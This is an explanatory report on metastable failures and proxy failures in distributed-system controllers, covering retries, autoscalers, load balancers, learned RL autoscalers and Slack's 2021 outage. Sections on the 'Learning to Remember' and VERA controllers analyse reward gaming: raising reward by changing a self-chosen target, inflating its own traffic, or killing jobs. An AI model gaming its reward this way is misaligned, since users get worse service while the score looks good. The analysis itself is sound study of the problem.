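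The talk *It is OK to be Metastable* (Charapko, 2024) gives a hypothetical example of a service with a capacity of 1,000 requests per second and a normal load of 750. A brief spike takes the load above 1,000, so requests pile up in memory. Garbage collection then takes more processor time, which reduces capacity and causes more requests to pile up. When the spike ends, even 750 requests per second are too many, and the operators have to reduce the load to below 500 before the service recovers. The service is therefore vulnerable whenever its load is between 500 and 1,000, and ordinary utilisation figures don't show where that range begins.

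Bronson and colleagues regard the loop as the root cause, because many different triggers can start it. If engineers fix only the trigger of the last outage, another trigger can cause the next one. They also argue that the loop often comes from a feature added to make the service more efficient or reliable.

Losing the contents of a cache can overload the database behind it. Suppose a database can answer 1,000 requests per second and a cache in front of it handles 90 percent of requests. The service can then accept 10,000 requests per second. If a restart empties the cache, all 10,000 go to the database. If the answers then arrive too late for the program to store them, the cache stays empty and the overload continues. With a cache that handles 99 percent, the service could accept 100,000 requests per second, but the database would face 100 times its capacity after such a restart. An autoscaler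 could make this worse by removing database servers that seem unnecessary while the cache is working.

In *Metastability and Distributed Systems*, the AWS engineer Brooker applies the argument to retries. Adding retries lowers the daily error rate, so a team that reviews this figure every week will conclude that more retries are better. But more retries can also turn a small outage into a long one. The error rate is a proxy for reliability, and here people, rather than software, are optimising it. Brooker agrees with most of the 2021 paper but thinks it overstates its novelty, because control engineers and health care researchers have long known about similar problems.

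The paper's examples are simplified versions of failures at Facebook, so on their own they provide little evidence about other companies. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) searched public incident reports from many organisations and found more examples. They classified these failures by whether the trigger and the loop each added load or reduced capacity.

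Later work tried to predict which services can get stuck. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) modelled a server that can handle 10 requests per second and normally receives 5. Clients give up after 5 seconds and retry up to five times. In a simulation, the load rose to 15 per second for 10 minutes and then returned to 5. When the queue had room for 150 requests, the server was still stuck when the simulation ended 30 minutes later, but it recovered when the queue had room for only 35.

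The difference comes from how long a request waits. At 10 requests per second, a full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear, so clients give up before the server reaches their requests. The server stays busy answering requests that nobody is waiting for, while the clients' retries keep the queue full. A queue of 35 takes 3.5 seconds, which is within the time limit. This matters for autoscalers because the server was vulnerable at only 50 percent utilisation. The longer queue would also look better on most days, since the server would reject fewer requests during short bursts.

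The researchers reproduced the failure on Amazon's infrastructure, using a test service that waits instead of doing real work. The failure followed a similar pattern to the one in the simulation, but the share of retries after the surge was 20 percent higher. They say such models have little practical value until engineers confirm the results on the real service.

Alvaro and colleagues examined a busier server that received 9.5 requests per second and could handle 10. Clients waited 9 seconds and retried up to three times. Arrivals doubled to about 20 per second for 200 seconds and then returned to 9.5, but the queue was still full 600 seconds later. When the researchers instead limited arrivals to 8 per second after the surge, the queue soon cleared. The model tracks only how many requests are in the queue and how many are waiting to retry. Once the queue exceeds about 65 requests, both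 numbers tend to grow. Without retries, this would be an M/M/1 queue, which always recovers at 9.5 arrivals per second.

### When stable controllers destabilise each other

A feedback loop can also form between two controllers that work well separately. *Icebergs in the Clouds* (Ford, 2012) describes a hypothetical company that rents two virtual servers and divides its traffic between them. Its load balancer compares their response times once a minute and moves traffic away from the slower one. The hardware's owner runs a power optimiser, which also acts once a minute. It raises the clock speed of busy processors and lowers that of underused ones to save electricity.

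Suppose server 1 receives slightly too much traffic. The balancer moves some of it away while the optimiser makes the server faster. Together they overcorrect, so a minute later server 1 is more underused than it had been overused. Both controllers then make a larger correction in the other direction.

A simplified calculation shows how the swings grow. Let the gap be the excess load on server 1 relative to its speed, and suppose that both controllers respond to this same gap, each removing 110 percent of it:

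| Minute | Gap with one controller | Gap with both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | −1 | −12 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 14.4 |
| 3 | −0.01 | −17.3 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 20.7 |

Either controller alone overshoots slightly and soon closes the gap. When both act at once, they remove 220 percent of it, so the gap reverses direction and grows to 1.2 times its previous size each minute. If they took turns and measured again before each action, the gap would shrink. But Ford notes that two clocks running at slightly different rates will eventually line up. The swings grow until all the traffic moves back and forth between the servers, which halves the service's capacity.

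Ford calls the example "perhaps contrived" and accepts that engineers might catch such a problem in testing. The example shows that the failure is possible, but not that it is likely. His point about ownership is more convincing. Engineers know how to make several controllers work together, but their methods usually assume that someone can describe all of them. Cloud companies have commercial reasons to keep their controllers secret, so the customer may not know that the power optimiser exists.

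*Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) gives this idea a mathematical form by representing requests as tokens that move between queues. In one example, a server handles three requests per round, and requests start to time out when more than four are waiting. The queue empties after a spike of eight requests but never empties after a spike of ten, even if no new requests arrive, because three retries replace the three requests that the server completes each round. The paper proves that a system in this model can get stuck only if it contains a feedback loop. A loop doesn't guarantee failure, since an ordinary queue has one and still recovers.

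*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the loops that can cause outages. It gives each component a number for how far it is from a good state, such as the excess length of a server's queue. A component's own actions never increase its number. A metastable fault exists when components form a loop in which each can take an action that raises the next one's number or stops it from falling. Whether the fault causes an outage depends on the order of the actions.

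The main case comes from a private report by a large gaming platform. A hand-written controller was supposed to keep a minimum number of servers active. Each server sent it regular signals, called heartbeats, to show that it was working. When a server's heartbeats stopped, the controller put that server to sleep and woke another.

After some servers crashed, the others became overloaded and began to miss heartbeats. The controller put any server that did so to sleep almost immediately, but replacements took much longer to wake. Meanwhile, the remaining servers had even more work, so they missed heartbeats too. When the replacements woke, they were also overloaded. The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed machines had recovered.

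This case meets the test for a proxy failure. The heartbeat was a proxy for whether a server was working. The controller responded to missing heartbeats as designed, but in doing so removed servers that the service needed. The case is better evidence than Ford's example because it happened, although outsiders can't check the private report.

The researchers designed a new controller that wakes the replacement first and delays the sleep command. The delay must be longer than the time it takes to wake a server plus the time limit for heartbeats. If waking takes 60 seconds and the limit is 10 seconds, the controller waits more than 70 seconds. They proved this works in their model, which assumes overload ends as soon as enough servers are active.

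They also cite an incident in which the loop ran through a machine's temperature, which few designers would have included in a model of their load balancer. After an air-conditioning failure, a processor overheated and a thermal controller put its server to sleep. The load balancer treated the sleeping server as idle and sent it more work, which kept it hot.

Learned controllers could form the same loops, since the definition depends on how components affect one another, not on whether a person wrote their rules. The definition also requires each component to settle down when its surroundings are stable, which may be hard to show for a neural network or an AI agent.

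### What the countermeasures cost

Load shedding means rejecting some requests so that the server can answer the rest. A server might, for example, reject new requests whenever it already has a certain number in progress. Some users then get errors, and someone has to decide whose requests to drop. Brooker notes that the business may dislike any order of priority. Shedding also needs a measure to trigger it, such as processor use or queue length, and this is another proxy that can be wrong. Google warns that rarely used code often fails when needed, and that complicated shedding rules can create their own feedback loops.

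Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue in the 2026 paper that shedding treats the symptom. In their model of a retry storm, the server can recover without rejecting any requests by answering original requests before retries. This seems a better remedy where the server can tell a retry from a new request, but it doesn't help if users' original requests alone exceed what the service can answer.

Retry limits address the loop more directly. In an example from IEEE Computer Society guidance, a service sends 5,000 requests per second to a dependency and limits retries to 2 percent of that, so retries add only 100 requests per second even if the dependency fails completely. AWS's *Retry behavior* recommends a mode with a retry quota as the default for all workloads. Another option is to let only one layer retry, which would reduce the 27 database requests in the earlier example to three. Limiting retries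 means that some requests fail when one more attempt would have saved them. This slightly raises the ordinary error rate, so a team judged on that figure has a reason to remove the limit.

Programs can also wait longer before each successive retry, which is called exponential backoff, and add a random delay so that they don't all retry at once. This gives an overloaded server time to catch up, but users wait longer when a quick retry would have worked.

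Slowing or damping the controllers remedies swings like those in Ford's example. If each controller removed 55 percent of the gap instead of 110 percent, the two together would remove 110 percent and the gap would soon close. But a damped controller responds more slowly to real problems. If only one were running, an initial gap of 10 would still be 4.5 after one minute and about 2 after two. On the gaming platform, delaying the sleep command means running two servers for a while when one might be enough, and leaving a server that really is faulty in service for longer.

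The simplest protection is to keep enough headroom to stay out of the vulnerable state. Charapko argues that this is sometimes impossible and otherwise expensive. In his example, the service is stable only below half its capacity. To carry 750 requests per second safely, it would need a capacity of more than 1,500 instead of 1,000. That would take at least 50% more servers, and most of the extra ones would be idle on a normal day. Even this much headroom may not be enough if the queue is too long, since the server that Isaacs and colleagues modelled could get stuck at half load.

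Charapko therefore thinks it reasonable to run in the vulnerable state if operators understand their workload, design the service to withstand common triggers and protect its weakest parts. The argument is persuasive for a service whose operators have tested where the danger begins and can reduce the load quickly. It is weaker where an autoscaler set the level of utilisation, because the autoscaler's target doesn't show where that threshold is and a new software version may move it. Charapko considers databases especially vulnerable because operators can't add capacity to them as quickly as to programs that store no data. He suggests protecting them by shedding load in the services that call them, though this makes those services worse for their users.

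## Controlled tests of autoscalers, load balancers and learned controllers

A controlled test can measure how badly a particular controller goes wrong, because researchers choose the fault or the traffic and run a second controller, or a healthy copy of the service, under the same conditions. Most published tests use a single service, often a simulated one. They cover hand-written rules and learned controllers but not AI agents.

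### Faults that distort an autoscaler's readings

Park (2026), in *Quantifying Autoscaler Vulnerabilities*, measured how some common faults would mislead a hand-written autoscaler that relied on resource use, mainly processor utilisation, as its proxy. Six virtual machines on Amazon's cloud ran a benchmark that imitates a social media site, including its database and cache. All six received the same ordinary traffic, and after 12.5 minutes three of them also had a fault that lasted five minutes.

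Park created the disk fault by pausing the machines' disks and the router fault by delaying all incoming traffic by 200 milliseconds. A third fault dropped half the messages between the web server and its database, and the remaining faults were attacks that flooded the machines with junk traffic. Park then put the highest reading from a 15-minute window into the Kubernetes formula and compared the server counts it gave with and without each fault. Park calls the utilisation targets of 50 and 85 percent service level objectives (SLOs), although they are not promises about what users receive.

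| Fault | Effect on processor use | Error in the calculated number of servers |
|---|---|---|
| Paused disks | Close to 100% | 67% too many on one machine type (85% target) |
| Flood of junk requests | High throughout the attack | 50% too many on one machine type (85% target) |
| Lost messages to the database | Higher, because of retries and error logging | 33% too many on several machine types (50% target) |
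| Delayed incoming traffic | Lower, because programs were waiting | Too few |

Suppose three servers normally peak at 50 percent utilisation. With an 85 percent target, the formula gives two servers. If a paused disk pushes the peak to 100 percent, the formula gives four.

Park treats the server count without a fault as the correct one. That is fair for junk traffic, but new servers with working disks might well help clear the backlog from a paused one. The lost database messages are more worrying as a possible cause of cascades, because retries made the web servers look busy, and adding web servers would send more requests to a database that was already hard to reach.

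The router fault produced the opposite error. Programs waited for the network while their processors sat idle, and the formula treats idle processors as a sign of low demand. This result is less certain than the others because the formula used the highest reading in the window. A five-minute dip can lower that reading only if the peak would otherwise have come during those five minutes.

Park puts the extra cost of the disk fault at up to $258 per month. That is roughly the price of keeping one unneeded machine for a whole month, since the largest compute-optimised machine in the test costs $0.344 per hour, or about $251 per month. An autoscaler that removed the machine after an hour would waste about 34 cents. The router fault would have saved $103 to $138 per month by leaving the service with too few servers, so an operator who looked only at the bill might mistake it for an improvement.

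Park also calculated when an autoscaler would move a service to a larger machine instead of adding servers, and found errors above 140 percent. The printed formula overstates these errors. At an 85 percent target, a rise in peak use from 65 to 100 percent should require a machine about 1.5 times as large, but the formula gives about 2.6 times.

The study is evidence that the same proxy can err in either direction, depending on the fault. It doesn't show how often this happens, because Park chose attacks strong enough to disturb the autoscaler. He also chose a severe software fault, since minor ones barely changed the readings. More importantly, he calculated the scaling decisions without carrying them out, so the test can't show whether a wrong decision would be corrected at the next reading or make that reading worse, or how it would affect users. Park suggests adding network latency to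 the autoscaler's triggers to catch the router fault, but did not test this.

### Learned autoscalers against a tuned rule

Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method Meta used for cooling, trains a controller to maximise a numerical reward over time. The reward is therefore the controller's proxy, and training does not protect anything the reward leaves out.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?*, trained controllers with six standard algorithms and compared them with the Kubernetes formula at a 70 percent utilisation target. Each controller managed one simulated service with between one and ten servers. Every 15 seconds, a learned controller received six readings, including utilisation, request rate, latency and errors, and could add or remove up to two servers. Its reward at each step was:

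reward = −(0.01 × number of servers + 1 × violation)

Here, violation is 1 if the slowest twentieth of requests took at least 500 milliseconds or if 5 percent of requests failed, and 0 otherwise. The researchers then rescaled the result to between −1 and 0, which doesn't change how outcomes rank.

This reward penalises violations heavily. Ten servers together subtract only 0.10 per step, so running all ten for the full simulated hour lowers the total reward by 21.6 more than running one, about the same as 22 violations. That seems a reasonable way to value reliability, but the violation term has only two values, so a step that narrowly misses the latency limit is penalised as much as one in which every user gets an error. During an overload too large for ten servers to handle, the reward is therefore higher with one server than with ten, unless the additional servers would end the overload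 sooner. The paper doesn't test such an overload, but a real outage could easily involve one.

The table shows the average number of violations for the rule and for controllers trained with three of the algorithms. All the learned controllers were trained only on the randomly wandering traffic.

| Traffic | Rule | PPO | SAC | DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Randomly wandering | 10.8 | 12.6 | 1.9 | 791.9 |
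| Bursty | 30.0 | 13.7 | 8.1 | 125.0 |
| One sudden spike | 15.0 | 19.1 | 18.9 | 300.0 |

The rule cost less than every learned controller that worked acceptably, on all six traffic patterns in the study. On bursty traffic, PPO had 54 percent fewer violations than the rule but cost 24 percent more, and SAC had fewer still but cost 48 percent more. On sudden spikes, the rule had fewer violations than any of the six learned controllers, so the study's figures don't support Zhang and colleagues' claim that learned controllers have an advantage there.

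The learned controllers trained on a reward that penalised servers lightly and violations heavily, so it isn't surprising that they bought more servers and cost more than the rule. By that reward, PPO did better than the rule on bursty traffic, because it avoided about 16 violations and the penalty for its extra servers was less than the penalty for 3. For an operator who gave violations less weight, a fair comparison on cost would require changing the reward and retraining the controllers.

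DDPG settled on a single server in every training run, which made it the cheapest controller and by far the worst for users. Its reward penalised saving money at users' expense, so this result reflects failed training. DDPG outputs a number on a continuous scale, which the researchers had to convert into one of five whole-number actions. Small changes in the output therefore usually left the reward unchanged and gave DDPG nothing to learn from. The researchers add that the training may also have been too short. The result does not meet the test for a proxy failure, because DDPG never learned to pursue its reward.

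Some violation counts exceed the 240 steps in a run, and the total costs are far too low for the stated price per server, so comparisons between controllers are probably more reliable than the absolute numbers.

The simulator is a larger limitation. It calculates utilisation as 5 percent plus 0.7 times the requests per minute that each server receives, and latency from the same quantity. Utilisation therefore always tracks demand and predicts latency, so the simulator could not reproduce the idle processors in Park's router fault. The rule did well with a reliable proxy, but this result provides little evidence of how either kind of controller behaves when the proxy is misleading.

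### How much depends on the comparison

*Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) retested three influential learned systems in simulation. One is an autoscaler from 2019, and the others, DeepRM and Decima, allocate computing resources to jobs. The researchers wrote down nine predictions before running the tests, and seven were wrong. Each prediction was that a learned system would degrade more than a hand-written one when readings arrived late, when a few jobs were far larger than usual, or when someone slightly altered the learned system's inputs.

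The autoscaler's results suggest that this reflects a weak comparison controller rather than the robustness of learned controllers. With readings 10 seconds old, the autoscaler beat the hand-written controller supplied with its simulator by 965 cost units, but the supplied controller had no safeguard against overreacting. On stale readings, the supplied controller swung between its lowest and highest numbers of servers, and load repeatedly reached about three times what the servers could handle.

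The researchers then switched to a rule with two safeguards from Kubernetes, a tolerance around the target and a wait before removing servers. This reduced the learned autoscaler's lead on late readings from 965 units to 23. With a utilisation target of 60 percent or more, the rule did better even on late readings. At the original 50 percent target, it was cheaper in all the other conditions, including normal operation.

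The supplied controller's swings are the clearest proxy failure in these tests. The controller responded to its measurement as designed, and its response caused the overloads. It was a hand-written rule, and two well-known safeguards were enough to prevent the problem.

Decima's published advantage over tuned hand-written schedulers was 21 percent on a real 25-machine cluster. Outsiders can't check that figure because the software its developers released doesn't include the comparison. The best result Khilji and colleagues could reproduce was a 3 percent advantage over a simpler scheduler. Decima also beat a stronger scheduler that Khilji's team wrote, so it may well be good.

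Small changes to the test could also reverse the result. When the researchers stopped the learned autoscaler from learning during the test, its cost in normal conditions rose from 204 to 609, and it performed worse than the supplied controller when readings were late. This matters for safety because an operator might prefer to freeze a learned controller so that it behaves as it did in testing, but freezing this one would have made the service much worse.

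Slight changes to its input readings led DeepRM to choose a different action in about 70 percent of the states examined, but its overall performance barely suffered. The researchers tested whether this was because many of the available actions are nearly equivalent, and found no support for that explanation. Such errors may average out in a simulator where one bad decision does little harm and no other service depends on the outcome, but an operator shouldn't assume that they would in a real data centre.

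### What the reward counts

The autoscaler's cost measure weighted meeting service targets at 0.90, the servers used at 0.09 and the number of changes at 0.01. In normal conditions, the learned controller made about 1,500 changes in each test window and the supplied rule made 56, but the difference hardly affected the score because changes had so little weight. When the researchers raised that weight to 0.30, the learned controller's deficit grew from 99 units to 487, though the same controller still won every test. In a real service, a new server may start with an empty cache and send extra requests to a database, so constant changes could harm a dependency that the cost measure doesn't include.

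Khilji and colleagues object to the weighted sum itself. They argue that a service target is something the system must meet, so treating it as one term among several is "a category error". With a weighted sum, a controller can make up for failing some users by using sufficiently few servers. They would prefer a hard limit that no saving can offset. This would stop the controller from trading service for savings, but the limit would still depend on a measurement, so a false reading could satisfy it.

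The paper makes a similar argument about researchers. Journals and conferences reward large reported gains, and researchers choose which controller to compare theirs with. A weaker one produces a larger gain, so the published margin is a poor guide to whether operators should use the system. This is Goodhart's law applied to research. The 965-unit lead shows how large the distortion can be. But the paper studied only three systems, two of them from overlapping teams, and did not examine how reviewers make decisions, so its claim that incentives cause the weak comparisons is plausible but unproven.

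### Rewarding a target that the controller chose

An autoscaler published in the same year has a more unusual reward. Shaikh, Reali and Femminella (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, trained a controller that doesn't set the number of servers directly. Once a minute, it chooses a utilisation target of 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent, and the ordinary Kubernetes autoscaler then works towards that target. It also chooses whether the gateway in front of the service admits one, two or three times the traffic in the recorded trace. Its reward is:

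reward = 0.55 × latency score + 0.25 × utilisation score + 0.12 × success score + 0.08 × stability score

The latency score is highest when average latency is 20 milliseconds or less, falls to half its maximum at 50 milliseconds and drops sharply beyond that. The success score depends on the share of requests answered, and the stability score penalises changes in the number of servers. The utilisation score is 1 when actual utilisation is within 10 percentage points of the target the controller has just chosen. Otherwise it is:

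utilisation score = exp(−((utilisation − chosen target) ÷ 50)²)

Shaikh and colleagues designed the score to reward the controller for declaring a target and then providing the servers to meet it. They worried that with a fixed ideal level of utilisation, the learned controller and the Kubernetes autoscaler would counteract each other, and the number of servers would keep rising and falling. They also intended the score to discourage running too many servers.

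A controller can raise this score by changing the target instead of the utilisation. The four targets, each with a margin of 10 points on either side, cover every level from 20 to 100 percent. Suppose utilisation is 85 percent and the target is 50 percent, which gives a score of about 0.61. If the controller changes the target to 90 percent, the score rises to 1, but users get no faster responses and Kubernetes no longer adds servers.

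The latency score prevents the reward from favouring a serious slowdown, though the reward could still favour somewhat slower service. After weighting, the change of target is worth about 0.10, and the controller would lose the same amount if average latency rose from 20 to about 31 milliseconds.

The score also penalises idle servers only weakly. With a target of 30 percent, a service using no processor time still scores 0.70.

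Admitting more traffic can also raise utilisation. If utilisation is 10 percent and the target is 30, tripling the traffic could bring it to the target. In the experiment, a program generated the extra requests, so answering them benefited no one. A real gateway can't create user demand, but a controller that could relax the gateway's admission limits might let in more work than a database behind the service could handle.

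The researchers tested the controller on two real Kubernetes clusters, replaying recorded traffic from Microsoft's cloud. In ten runs, it kept average latency within 50 milliseconds 98.8 percent of the time, using 11.7 servers on average. A simpler learned controller, less able to use recent history, did so 49.6 percent of the time with 1.3 servers. Average utilisation was nearly the same, at 15.8 and 14.1 percent. If both had set a 30 percent utilisation target, their utilisation scores based on those averages would have been about 0.92 and 0.90, although the first controller served users far better.

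The successful controller chose a target of 30 percent for most of the test, which kept plenty of servers running, rather than taking the riskier option of raising the target. The hand-written Kubernetes autoscaler it was compared with had a fixed target of 50 percent and kept latency within the limit only 43.5 percent of the time. Setting that target to 30 percent might have achieved much of the improvement without any learning.

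Some evidence suggests that the traffic control affected the reward. In one run, the researchers fixed it at its lowest setting, and the trained controller used about 9 servers and earned an average reward of 0.64. In another run on the same cluster, the controller could change the setting, and it used about 24 servers and earned 0.74. More traffic would lead Kubernetes to start more servers, and latency was lower in the second run. These results are consistent with the controller gaining reward by multiplying its own traffic, but two single runs are weak evidence, and the underlying demand may have differed between them.

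Shaikh and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the reward's weights by changing each weight by half and rescoring the finished runs. The ranking of the controllers stayed the same. But they did not train new controllers, so the check can't show how controllers trained with other weights would have behaved.

Designers sometimes spot such loopholes in advance. In *VERA*, Pramono, Ren and Peng (2026) trained a controller to set memory limits for large scientific jobs, rewarding it for keeping the limit close to actual use. The system kills any job that needs more memory than its limit allows. The researchers realised that the controller could earn more reward overall by cutting memory until a job was killed, because later rewards for efficiency could outweigh the penalty. They prevented this by ending the training run at the first such kill.

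Pramono and colleagues also had to handle jobs that had barely started. These jobs use almost no memory, so a simple efficiency reward would reward the controller for cutting the memory limit just before a job needed more memory. They therefore gave no efficiency reward in this phase and added a penalty for cutting the limit. With a small penalty, the controller reclaimed 31.6 percent of the spare memory over 100 runs, and its limit would have been too low in one case. The largest penalty prevented that case but reduced the saving to 9.6 percent.

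The standard Kubernetes memory controller would have set the limit too low in 30 of the runs. As in Park's study, the researchers recorded the recommendations but did not apply them, so no job failed because of a wrong limit, and they could not observe how a job would respond to a lower limit.

### Why a failing server looks idle

Load balancers face a similar problem when a server's easiest way to score well is to do no work. Little's law explains the sinkholing that Google observed. If a balancer keeps the number of unanswered requests equal across servers, a server that finishes each request in a hundredth of the time will receive a hundred times as many requests.

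Suppose nine healthy servers take 100 milliseconds per request, while a tenth has lost its connection to the database and returns an error after 1 millisecond. The broken server receives 100 requests for every one that each healthy server receives, which is 100 of every 109 requests, or about 92 percent. A policy that sent requests to each server in turn would give it 10 percent.

Real balancers are unlikely to go this far, because in light traffic most servers have no unanswered requests and the count often can't distinguish between them. But they err in the same direction, and the error grows as the failure gets faster.

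Processor utilisation can mislead in the same way, since returning an error usually takes little work. So can latency on its own, because the broken server responds fastest. A balancer needs some information about whether responses are correct, which Google's fix provided by counting errors.

### Prequal and the decision to stop balancing load

Google built Prequal (Probing to Reduce Queuing and Latency), a hand-written method rather than a learned one, to replace its utilisation-based load balancer. According to Wydrowski and colleagues, it builds on the power of d choices, in which a sender checks the condition of a few servers and picks the best. Because those few are chosen at random, senders are less likely to all pick the same lightly loaded server.

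Prequal probes servers for their latency and number of requests in progress. Probing before every request would add a delay, so Prequal sends probes separately from requests and can use one reply for more than one decision. Each reply gets older as the sender reuses it, but the designers chose this slightly stale information over a longer average of processor use.

In one controlled test, the load-balancing policy that did better on a proxy measure, even processor use, did worse for users. Chugh's *Prequal*, a blog post about Google's paper, describes an experiment that steadily increased the load on 100 copies of a program. The older policy, weighted round-robin, spread processor use more evenly than Prequal did, but when the load reached 1.74 times the program's guaranteed processor time, it returned errors for more than a quarter of requests. Prequal returned no errors at any load in the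 test.

The cause is the same as in Google's earlier example, where a few machines had no spare capacity. The experiment is strong evidence against aiming for equal utilisation on shared machines, but it is less relevant to a service whose machines are identical and run nothing else.

Google reports that in production, requests in progress on YouTube's most crowded servers fell to between a fifth and a tenth of their former level, and peak memory use fell by 10 to 20 percent. When the paper appeared, Prequal had been running on YouTube for more than two years, and Chugh says more than 20 large services use it. Prequal has been used for far longer and more broadly than any of the learned autoscalers above were in their tests, but no outside group has the data to repeat Google's comparison.

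Wydrowski and colleagues also say that Prequal lets Google run YouTube and other systems at much higher utilisation. This saves money but leaves less spare capacity, and results from ordinary days don't show whether there would be enough if a whole data centre failed.

A related difficulty arises in later work on serving language models. These servers store the results of earlier calculations, so a request that begins with the same text as a previous one needs less computation. A balancer can therefore send each request to the server most likely to have useful results stored. llm-d's *Predicted latency based scheduling for LLMs*, a project blog, argues that this is an unstable guide because most requests benefit little from stored results, and even a large benefit often collapses as traffic changes. The project instead chooses servers by predicted latency, which is closer to what users care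 about, but choosing by predicted latency alone would still favour a server that returned errors quickly.

### No test of a full cascade

The studies broadly agree that a tuned hand-written rule is hard to beat in ordinary conditions. Learned controllers helped most with irregular traffic, and usually did so by running more servers. The studies also agree that a single measure of load is a poor guide to demand once something else affects it. They give much less support to any general claim that learned controllers are safer or more dangerous than rules, because the result often depended on the comparison controller, the weights or the simulator.

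None of these tests reproduces a cascade across several services. Park came closest to testing a dependency when he dropped messages between a web server and its database, but his autoscaler never added the servers it requested, so the extra servers could not overload the database. He lists cascading failures among the cases his study does not cover. Zhang and colleagues simulated one service and left planning for chains of failures to future work. Khilji and colleagues used simulators that do not model competition between programs or the failure of individual components.

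Shaikh and colleagues scaled a service on real clusters, but it was a single program that factorises numbers and does not use a database. They acknowledge that scaling one part of a larger service can overwhelm or starve another. Google's production results come from systems with many dependencies, but they describe the balancer's effect on the servers it manages.

A test of the full mechanism would need at least two services that share a dependency with limited capacity. It would also need autoscalers that act on their readings, clients that retry failed requests, and measurements of what users of both services receive. Researchers could then inject a fault, such as Park's network delay, and see whether an autoscaler that removed servers from one service also brought down the other.

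## Incident reports: autoscalers that removed needed servers

On 4 January 2021, a network fault much like the one in Park's tests led an autoscaler to remove servers from Slack, a workplace messaging service, at about the time users were losing access to it. Slack described the outage in an engineering post, *Slack's Outage on January 4th 2021*, and in a root cause analysis, Slack (2021), which the company shared only on request and the news site The Stack published. These company accounts can establish which controllers acted and in what order, but not what would have happened without the autoscaler. The rules they describe depend on measured server use, and there is no sign that a learned controller chose any of the actions.

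### Slack's outage of 4 January 2021

Slack's outage happened on the first working day of the year for many people. Slack's traffic drops over the holidays, and when users return, their apps have little recent data stored and download more than usual. Slack ran its services in separate private networks on Amazon's cloud, AWS, connected by hubs called transit gateways. AWS manages these hubs and is supposed to enlarge them automatically, but one did not grow fast enough and started dropping packets, the small units in which networks carry data. AWS's controller was therefore the first to fall short, but this was not a proxy failure because the controller acted too slowly rather than wrongly.

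Some customers saw errors from about 6:00 am Pacific time. At 6:57, Slack was still sending 99 percent of messages successfully, compared with more than 99.999 percent on a normal day. The usual burst of reminders and automated messages arrived at 7:00. Slack's web servers handle users' requests by calling other services across the network, and each request occupies one of a fixed number of threads while it is in progress. As more packets went missing, threads waited longer for replies, until the web servers ran out of capacity and Slack went down.

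The autoscaler used two signals, processor utilisation and the share of threads in use. Because so many threads were waiting, processor utilisation fell and the autoscaler removed web servers. Thread use then rose sharply, and between 7:01 and 7:15 the autoscaler tried to add 1,200 servers. *Slack's Jan 2021 outage*, an outside engineer's commentary published on Surfing Complexity, compares the thread signal to the emergency scale-up rules that Netflix calls hammers.

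A provisioning service had to configure and test every new server. It was working over the same faulty network, so each server took longer to set up. The service also kept a file open for each server it was setting up, and with so many in progress it reached the operating system's limit on open files. It also exceeded an AWS quota. According to the root cause analysis, setup took longer and longer until the attempts timed out at 30 minutes.

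Most of the new servers therefore never took traffic, but they still counted towards the maximum size of the group. Slack had set that maximum at several times the number of servers it needed at peak, and the broken servers filled it. Staff had to remove them by hand.

The engineers also had no working dashboards, because the dashboards connected to their database through the transit gateways. They couldn't start new dashboard servers because those also depended on the provisioning service. Several engineers had logged in to web servers to investigate, and lost their connections when the autoscaler removed the machines. The engineers then switched off scale-down.

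Slack's engineers found the open-file limit at about 8:05 and raised it at 8:13. Healthy servers began to enter service, and by 9:15 most customers could use Slack again. Errors stayed above normal until 10:40, when AWS finished adding network capacity.

### Why the two signals disagreed

These figures are illustrative, not Slack's. A server has 8 processor cores and 100 threads, and receives 300 requests per second. Each request needs 20 milliseconds of processor time and 80 milliseconds of waiting. The cores do 300 × 0.02 = 6 seconds of work per second, so 6 of the 8 (75 percent) are busy. Each request holds a thread for 0.1 seconds, so 30 of the 100 threads are in use.

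If waiting rises to 980 milliseconds, each request holds a thread for one second, so 100 threads can complete only 100 requests per second. That keeps 2 cores busy. The table applies the proportional formula from the first section to a group of 30 such servers.

| | Normal network | Slow network |
|---|---|---|
| Requests completed per server per second | 300 | 100 |
| Processor utilisation | 75% | 25% |
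| Threads in use | 30% | 100% |
| Servers calculated from a 75% processor target | 30 | 10 |
| Servers calculated from a 50% thread target | 18 | 60 |

The thread signal changes the server count in the safer direction, but 60 servers may still not be enough. Users are sending 9,000 requests per second, and 60 servers can complete 6,000. If each request still takes one second, the thread reading stays at 100 percent and the next calculation gives 120 servers, which can handle all the requests.

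Adding servers increases delay if the network itself is the bottleneck. Suppose the network can carry the traffic for only 3,000 requests per second, however many servers there are. Doubling the group from 30 servers to 60 then raises the number of requests in progress from 3,000 to 6,000, and each request takes two seconds instead of one. Doubling the group again doubles the delay again. Users get no more answers, but they may well send more retries.

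In this case, the 10 servers kept by the processor rule would complete the same 3,000 requests per second. Removing the other 20 does no harm until the network recovers. Then 9,000 requests per second arrive at 10 servers whose processors can handle at most 4,000. Netflix's *Scryer* (2013) describes this risk from experience with Amazon's autoscaler. Traffic drops during an outage, the autoscaler removes servers, and too few are left to handle the rush of retries once the fault is fixed. At the time, new servers at Netflix took 10 to 45 minutes to start.

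### What the autoscaler caused

The network fault would almost certainly have taken Slack down even without an autoscaler. It caused the long waits that exhausted the web servers, and it cut off the dashboards. The root cause analysis doesn't mention the scale-down, and the engineering post's timeline calls it moderate. Slack doesn't say how many servers the autoscaler removed, so we can't tell how much their removal hastened or worsened the outage.

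The scale-down still counts as a proxy failure because the autoscaler, responding to low processor use as designed, removed capacity that users needed and disconnected the people trying to find the fault. But it contributed only slightly to the outage, and Slack's staff soon stopped it.

The scale-up probably did more damage. More servers were a reasonable response to exhausted threads, but the autoscaler's signals did not include how many servers the provisioning service could set up at once. The autoscaler overloaded that service, leaving Slack short of web servers for about an hour. An autoscaler can overload a shared database in a similar way, but here it overloaded the service it needed to add servers.

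The network was also partly to blame for that hour, because it slowed the provisioning service and kept some new servers from reaching it at all. When provisioning worked after 8:13, Slack's staff took this as a sign that the network had improved. Raising the file limit at 7:15 might therefore have achieved much less.

### Slack's outage of 12 May 2020

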